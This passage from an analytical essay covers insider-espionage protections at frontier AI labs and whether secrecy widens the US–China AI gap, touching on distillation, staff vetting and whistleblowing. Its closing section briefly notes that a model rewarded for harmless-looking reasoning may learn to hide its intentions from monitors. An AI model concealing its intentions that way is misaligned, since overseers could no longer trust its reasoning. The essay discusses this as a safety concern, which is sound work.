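On these numbers, the cheapest step brings most of the benefit. Moving to ISL2 removes 940 people from the list, and ISL4 removes only 48 more. The higher levels could help more than the table suggests, because at ISL2 little except a manager's judgement stops the list from growing again. They could also help less, because a spy who knows that only 12 people have the recipe will concentrate on those 12.

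At ISL2, Dr Chen would lose perhaps a day while her manager contacted the other team. New employees would take longer to learn how the lab works because they could no longer browse everyone's experiments. RAND considers these drawbacks small.

At ISL3, somebody on the list has to write the summary. If the data team asked ten questions a week and each took two hours to answer safely, answering them would take the recipe team 20 hours a week, half of one person's time. Diagnosing faults would suffer more, because a training run can go wrong through the data, the recipe or their interaction, and few people at ISL3 can see both. Staff could no longer use their own laptops and would have trouble copying text out of a protected document.

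The largest delays come at ISL4. The recipe runs on machines with no internet connection, so an engineer cannot fix a fault from home at night. Researchers need approval for conference trips, and the lab reviews their papers before publication. They also cannot use coding assistants hosted by another company. A frontier lab could run its own model inside the compartment instead, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to all of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Each compartment would therefore need its own assistant, which would have less information about the rest of the lab's work.

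At ISL5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe, so administrators who cannot read technical material pass on her question. Two people later hand over the answer on a drive at a designated place.

When a lab restricts information matters as much as the level it chooses. If the lab let everyone read the recipe for six months before moving it to ISL4, 988 people outside the list might still remember parts of it. New restrictions therefore mostly protect the next method. Employees also leave, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a lab there cannot keep an engineer from joining a rival for two years, as some Korean chip makers do. Its main protections are confidentiality agreements and limits on what it tells each person.

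### What labs do in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe a mixture of measures from RAND's different levels. Many rely on people whom the newspapers do not name:

| Company | Measure | Basis of the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices; hires from the CIA | Financial Times, citing an unnamed person familiar with its plans |
| OpenAI | Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, as head of corporate security since August 2025 | A named appointment |
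| Anthropic | Staff from US intelligence agencies in "internal risk" roles, who watch its own employees | Financial Times, citing an unnamed person familiar with its plans |
| Anthropic | Strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk | The company's own statement to the Financial Times |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | Financial Times, with no named source |
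| Google | Software called Facade that analyses staff activity and records of document access | The Korea Daily, which partly follows The Wall Street Journal |
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Advice on strangers, hotel bars and industry events | New York Times, partly from unnamed employees |

According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times article, even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the closed building. The Korea Daily reports that labs also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners cannot read them. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets.

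Security training is an ISL2 measure, and monitoring staff behaviour is an ISL3 measure. Requiring two people to approve access resembles a rule RAND introduces for insights at ISL4. The travel advice IANS describes falls short of ISL4, because employees can ignore advice but would need permission to travel under RAND's rules. This mix of measures roughly fits the security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). That report is about hackers, so it is weaker evidence about spies among the staff.

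Even if these reports are accurate, they describe what companies have set up, not how well it works. Google, for example, has used Facade since 2018, according to the Korea Daily, but took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Either the software did not flag what he did or nobody followed up, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Hiring figures are somewhat firmer evidence of how much effort the companies are making. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year and that Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk consultancy, said demand "outstrips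 the supply of people with relevant experience". Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown quickly, so part of the increase may reflect their size.

OpenAI now asks more of applicants for jobs investigating insider risk. In early 2024 it advertised for an investigator with three years' experience, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Its current advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years, a US government security clearance and the ability to search security logs for unusual behaviour. The clearance requirement favours former officials, who understand foreign intelligence services well but may know less about how researchers work together.

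### Lost collaboration and speed

Researchers' main practical objection is that barriers against spies also keep colleagues from sharing their work. Two teams may run the same expensive failed experiment because neither is allowed to read the other's results, or somebody may miss a useful combination of two methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts who wanted strict measures generally did not deny these drawbacks, and that the disagreement was about when the protection justified them. Opinions on physical measures differed by professional background. Former intelligence staff mostly thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

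The American atomic bomb project offers some evidence both for and against limiting what staff know about a project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos took nine months to solve three calculation problems without knowing what they were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. He told the story decades later, and the group had also reorganised its work, so the ninefold speed-up does not measure how much secrecy had slowed them. But scientists inside the laboratory could discuss one another's work fairly freely, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

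A lab can reduce the cost by applying stricter protection to fewer methods. RAND lets each organisation decide which insights are sensitive, so a lab could put its three or four most valuable methods at ISL3 and leave the rest at ISL2. But it is hard to identify those methods early enough, since an idea may look ordinary until a large experiment shows that it works.

### Surveillance of staff

RAND's benchmark for ISL4 includes a programme that combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure. Huxiu reports that some security officers want to go further and advise checking employees' social lives and finances, and even using lie detectors.

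Lie detectors are a poor way to screen employees for spies. US law bars most private employers from using them, with narrow exceptions. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Any method of screening whole workforces for rare spies, including software that looks for unusual behaviour, has a version of this problem.

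A less intrusive programme would monitor access to sensitive files more closely than it monitors people. A lab can record who opens a file, when and from which computer, without reading anyone's private messages. It can tell staff what it records, and require someone outside the security team to approve any deeper investigation. This would not detect an employee who describes a method from memory at a restaurant, but reading messages probably wouldn't either.

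Companies also tend not to monitor their top executives. Huxiu says that security teams have no veto over executives and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of an executive being compromised, though that figure would be hard to check. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may already be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommends giving other people a way to intervene, according to Ma. If a lab asks its engineers to report their relationships, they can reasonably expect its chief executive to do the same.

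### Barriers to whistleblowing

A system that catches spies will also catch an employee who gives a document to a regulator or a journalist. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks. At ISL4, RAND recommends "canary traps", slightly different versions of a sensitive document that reveal who leaked it, whether a spy or a whistleblower.

Because compartmentalisation limits employees to one part of a project, they may be unable to tell that the whole project is dangerous, or that the company's public account of it is false.

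RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2 for staff who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. Someone who thinks a model is unsafe may need a different route. American trade-secret law protects employees who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A Californian law in force since January 2026 also protects certain staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law clearly helps someone who goes to the press, or who is worried about something serious that is legal and short of a catastrophe.

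Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 shows how preventing leaks can conflict with encouraging employees to report security weaknesses. He said he had warned the board that the company's security was too weak to protect its key secrets from foreign states. OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak and said his warnings had not led to the dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but other employees who found a weakness might have hesitated to report it after seeing what happened to him.

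A lab could give a small safety group access to every compartment and a reporting channel that the security team cannot read, but members of that group would be exceptionally valuable to a spy. RAND's ISL5 forbids anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments, so a lab at that level could not have such a group without breaking its strictest security rule.

### Suspicion of researchers of Chinese origin

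Winton and Jarvie report that some experts link espionage in California to the state's large Chinese population, which the experts say makes it easier for spies to blend in. Even if they are right, that is very little evidence about whether any one resident is a spy. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 3,800 are from China. Five of the 10,000 are spies, and four of those five are from China. A lab that suspected every researcher from China would be wrong about 3,796 of them and would miss the fifth spy.

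The Justice Department's China Initiative is the best evidence of what can go wrong. MIT Technology Review's 2021 analysis found 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or grants. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted or pleaded guilty, but that share is hard to interpret because some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China.

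Several of the China Initiative's cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The initiative also included strong cases, such as the one against Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation. When the Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, the official in charge said he had not found that prejudice drove its decisions, but he said its name and approach had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

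*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A Stanford research centre later estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better Chinese job offers came in the same years, so the initiative probably caused only part of the rise.

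Departures matter for security because a scientist who moves to China takes years of experience along, lawfully and without copying a file. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist working in California whom it had accused of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. In AI, many more scientists could leave. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China.

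Witnesses argued over the same problem at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, answered that "we should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The two positions are compatible, because the campaign Shedd described is a good reason to look for the Chinese state's agents but not to suspect everyone with Chinese parents.

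A restriction based on nationality briefly disrupted Anthropic that same month. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone and barred its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

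### Vetting by conduct

Just Security proposes that labs judge people by their contacts and behaviour, as some defence companies already do. Under an American rule on military technology, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. Employers can instead ask about "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing dealings with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

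The depth of the check would depend on how much harm a person could do. A lab would confirm most employees' legal status and look for their names on government lists. It would review the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities. The few employees who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and accept repeated checks, including on their finances.

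Ding's case suggests that monitoring employees' behavior could work better than screening them by nationality. His secret job, his uploads and his false badge record would have singled him out from the thousands of Google employees who shared his nationality.

This approach can still be unfair. "Continuing dealings with nationals" of China could include weekly calls to a parent. If a lab counts family ties as a warning sign, immigrants will fail the screening more often than other employees, whatever the policy is called. It would be better for the lab to ask everyone about undeclared jobs, payments from foreign governments and requests for information about their work. A family tie would then matter mainly as a possible source of pressure, and the lab could offer help to anyone who reports being threatened.

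In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written consent and provide a copy of the report on request. But Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government, which offered help with vetting in NSPM-11, could keep the secret information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation.

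Withholding the evidence would protect the government's sources, but an employee who cannot see it cannot point out that they have been mistaken for someone with the same name. The government could let an independent reviewer with a security clearance examine the file and hear the employee's side before anyone loses a job because of a recommendation.

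## How much protection can change

Even if a lab vetted its staff well and never lost a file, foreign rivals could still do their own research, read published papers, download open-weight models and hire people lawfully. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits Chinese AI capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from America and the use of American models at work.

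Better protection at the labs mainly reduces distillation and espionage. It does little to stop researchers who return to China from taking their know-how with them, and it has no effect on what Chinese labs develop on their own. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to China's progress. There is indirect evidence in how far behind Chinese models are, who builds them and how quickly they match a new advance.

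### The gap in months

A gap of seven months usually means that the best Chinese model performs like the best American model of seven months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The time China will take to reach today's American level has to be forecast, and it could be longer or shorter than seven months.

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Clark (2026) reports similar work by Britain's AISI on models' hacking skills in *Import AI 465*.

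| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

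The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, the model did about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI also used unpublished tests, which a developer cannot prepare for. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to lead, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

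Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Such figures depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 3 points on one set of mathematics problems (100 to 97) and by 34 points on an unpublished programming test (78 to 44).

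Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also did much better on some tests than on others. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of 6 to 12 months might have disappeared. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment covered only hacking, so K3 may have been close to the best models in conversation but far behind them in long technical tasks.

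The gap seems to have narrowed until the middle of 2026. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss anything either side keeps for internal use.

### Where DeepSeek's people and methods came from

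DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. The fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek in 2023 and hired many young graduates of Chinese universities.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers. Of the 201 whose history they could find, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had spent time at American institutions. No American lab's vetting or exit procedures could have affected those 111 researchers. But a career history does not show where an idea came from, and DeepSeek's researchers had read the same American papers as everyone else.

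Experienced people also move lawfully. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Pay still draws researchers to America. Epoch AI estimates that junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. It also says the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But America's draw may be weakening. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89 percent drop in the movement of AI talent to the United States. Chinese researchers who never come to America cannot take an American lab's secrets home, but they do add to China's own capability.

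Knowledge flows towards America as well. DeepSeek published its own inventions, including a more efficient form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another) and a simpler method of reinforcement learning. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

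DeepSeek's low reported cost led some people to suspect theft, though the figure covers only a final training run. In its report on V3, the model behind R1, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. In 2025 DeepSeek put the further cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, a figure with similar limits.

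The fair comparison for the cost of DeepSeek's V3 is another lab's final training run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the general fall in training costs. As a competitor, he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but if he was right, that general fall explains V3's cost without theft or an extraordinary breakthrough.

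### How long the secret of reasoning models lasted

Reasoning models are the best case for measuring how long an AI secret lasts, because the dates are public and OpenAI did not publish its method.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, a secret OpenAI project that solves simple mathematics problems |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 and hides its full reasoning |
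| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba releases a preview of QwQ |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases an experimental reasoning model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1's weights and describes its method |

OpenAI's preview came out 69 days before DeepSeek's and 130 days before R1. If Q* was an early version of the same work, OpenAI had kept the method secret for at least ten months before releasing the preview. Competitors then learned from the release that the approach worked. OpenAI also said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more time to think, which saved competitors from testing many other ideas.

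Copying may have helped too. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's reasoning, which was supposed to stay hidden. DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's paper describes R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by trying problems and having a program check its answers, with no worked examples to imitate. Other teams have since reproduced the effect on smaller models. So DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning to make the method work, although having it might have saved time.

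Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins, within seven months of its release. Both cases involve famous products that competitors were keen to match. A small improvement to a training recipe might stay secret for years because nobody outside the lab knows it exists, and such secrets cannot appear in a list of cases like this one.

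### What distillation added

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese models vary widely. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential" to their rise and bases this on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Those papers are good evidence that researchers want to copy American models' reasoning, but weaker evidence of how much they gained. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation gives a reasoning model a useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

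Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, judged from Anthropic's figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. That much data could "meaningfully improve" the two companies' post-training, but he doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit in months. Data from a stronger model sometimes makes the model trained on it worse, and that model still has to learn from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, which requires chips.

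Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Its evidence includes versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's outputs. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the Qwen version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, so distillation transferred much less of R1's ability to the smaller model. The compute saving also varied enormously between tests.

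If growth in chips and better methods together make the leading labs 14 times as effective each year, a threefold saving from distillation equals roughly five months of their progress (ln 3 / ln 14 ≈ 0.42 years). Ending distillation completely might then lengthen Chinese labs' lag from seven months to a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs would look for other training data and could still learn from open models.

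Distillation may also make the gap look smaller than it is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a copier can approach a model's benchmark scores without acquiring its ability to recover from mistakes during a long task. GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's tests fit this argument. It matched Claude Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, at about 91 percent each, but scored 42 percent to Opus's 61 on the unpublished programming test. However, a lab that tuned its model for well-known tests without distilling anything could get the same pattern. The White House also says that distilled models fall short of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites the hacking skills of an earlier Z.ai model.

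### Why secrecy might buy little

If competitors soon rediscover most ideas and chips are the main limit on progress, the gap between them and the leading labs should depend on chip supply, and better security should barely change it.

DeepSeek's experience with V4 supports this view. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, writes that DeepSeek tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release significantly. No stolen training method would have solved that problem. Epoch AI likewise thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too, though it calls this a weak guess.

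The number of Chinese labs makes rediscovery more likely. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong ones. Suppose twelve labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a method in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it that year is 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²). If that lab publishes the method, as Chinese labs often do, the other eleven have it too.

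### Why it might buy much

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that American labs had stopped publishing their advances. He expected this to put a few of them far ahead, with secrets as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more compute, unless those secrets leaked. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

Chinese models stayed within about a year of the American ones, but that alone does not show that he was right, because rediscovery and distillation would have had the same result. The timing of a rival's release is more informative. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. If DeepSeek had been receiving such material about reasoning models since late 2023, it could have released one at about the same time as OpenAI released o1.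 Its preview came ten weeks later, which fits a team that started or sped up after seeing o1. This is some evidence against wholesale theft of OpenAI's method, although spies might have obtained it without passing it to DeepSeek.

Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful comparison with trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. But trading firms, unlike OpenAI with o1, do not have to sell a product that shows competitors what is possible.

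Small gains also compound. Ten secrets that each save 10 percent of compute make a lab about 2.9 times as efficient (1 / 0.9¹⁰). A lab's advantage from better methods therefore depends on how quickly methods improve and how long competitors take to match them. The table uses two of the earlier estimates of yearly progress and assumes that every improvement stays secret for the same length of time.

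| Time competitors take to match a method | Leader's advantage if methods improve 2.8 times a year | If they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 10 times |

If algorithms improve at the lower rate, even a full year of secrecy is worth much less than the tenfold lead in computing power that some American labs have over Chinese ones. At the higher rate, the two are worth the same. The value of secrecy therefore depends partly on the speed of algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured badly.

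Security measures can also slow a lab's own work. Aschenbrenner thought a 10 percent slowdown would be worth accepting for the country, though it might hurt a single lab. At the lower rate, a lab that slowed by 10 percent and doubled its competitors' delay from four months to eight would raise its advantage from 1.4 to about 1.9. If the measures didn't lengthen the delay, the lab's advantage would fall slightly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say whether the stricter levels are worthwhile, because the answer depends on the insight, the attacker and where AI is heading.

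A lead of a few months would be worth much more if AI speeds up AI research. At three times today's pace, a lab would make a year's worth of progress in four months, while a rival with weaker models would speed up less. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may already be widening for this reason. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would not. Secrecy does not guarantee that the leading lab would use the extra time to be careful.

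tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what would happen if American labs slowed down on purpose. If Chinese progress depends mostly on American models and methods, China would slow down too. If it is mostly homegrown, China would catch up. No such slowdown has lasted long enough to test this, and the evidence so far points to a mixture. DeepSeek's mostly Chinese-trained staff and its own published methods show a strong homegrown part, while the scale of the alleged distillation suggests that Chinese labs think American models are worth considerable trouble to copy.

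### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy also keeps information from people who want to check whether a model is safe. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of the leading American models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off. Outsiders cannot make such versions when the weights are secret, so they need the developer's help. A government body can usually get that help, but a university group or a foreign regulator may not.

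Measures against copying can also close off research. According to Interconnects, Google stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation, after prominent early research had built on that reasoning.

Labs can reply that they can guard their methods and still publish what they learn about safety, as they have sometimes done. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Neither publication explained how to train a better model.

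Deciding whether to share a safety technique is harder when it also makes a model more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want. It later became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. A lab that discovered something similar today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even if it would make every other lab's models safer.

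Outsiders also need some facts about training before they can judge a safety claim. If a lab rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions, which makes reading its reasoning a less reliable safety check. The lab can say whether it did this without publishing the rest of its method. But if the lab alone decides what counts as secret, it can also withhold an embarrassing result and cite security as the reason. An independent reviewer who sees the full record could check those decisions, though one more person would then know the secrets.
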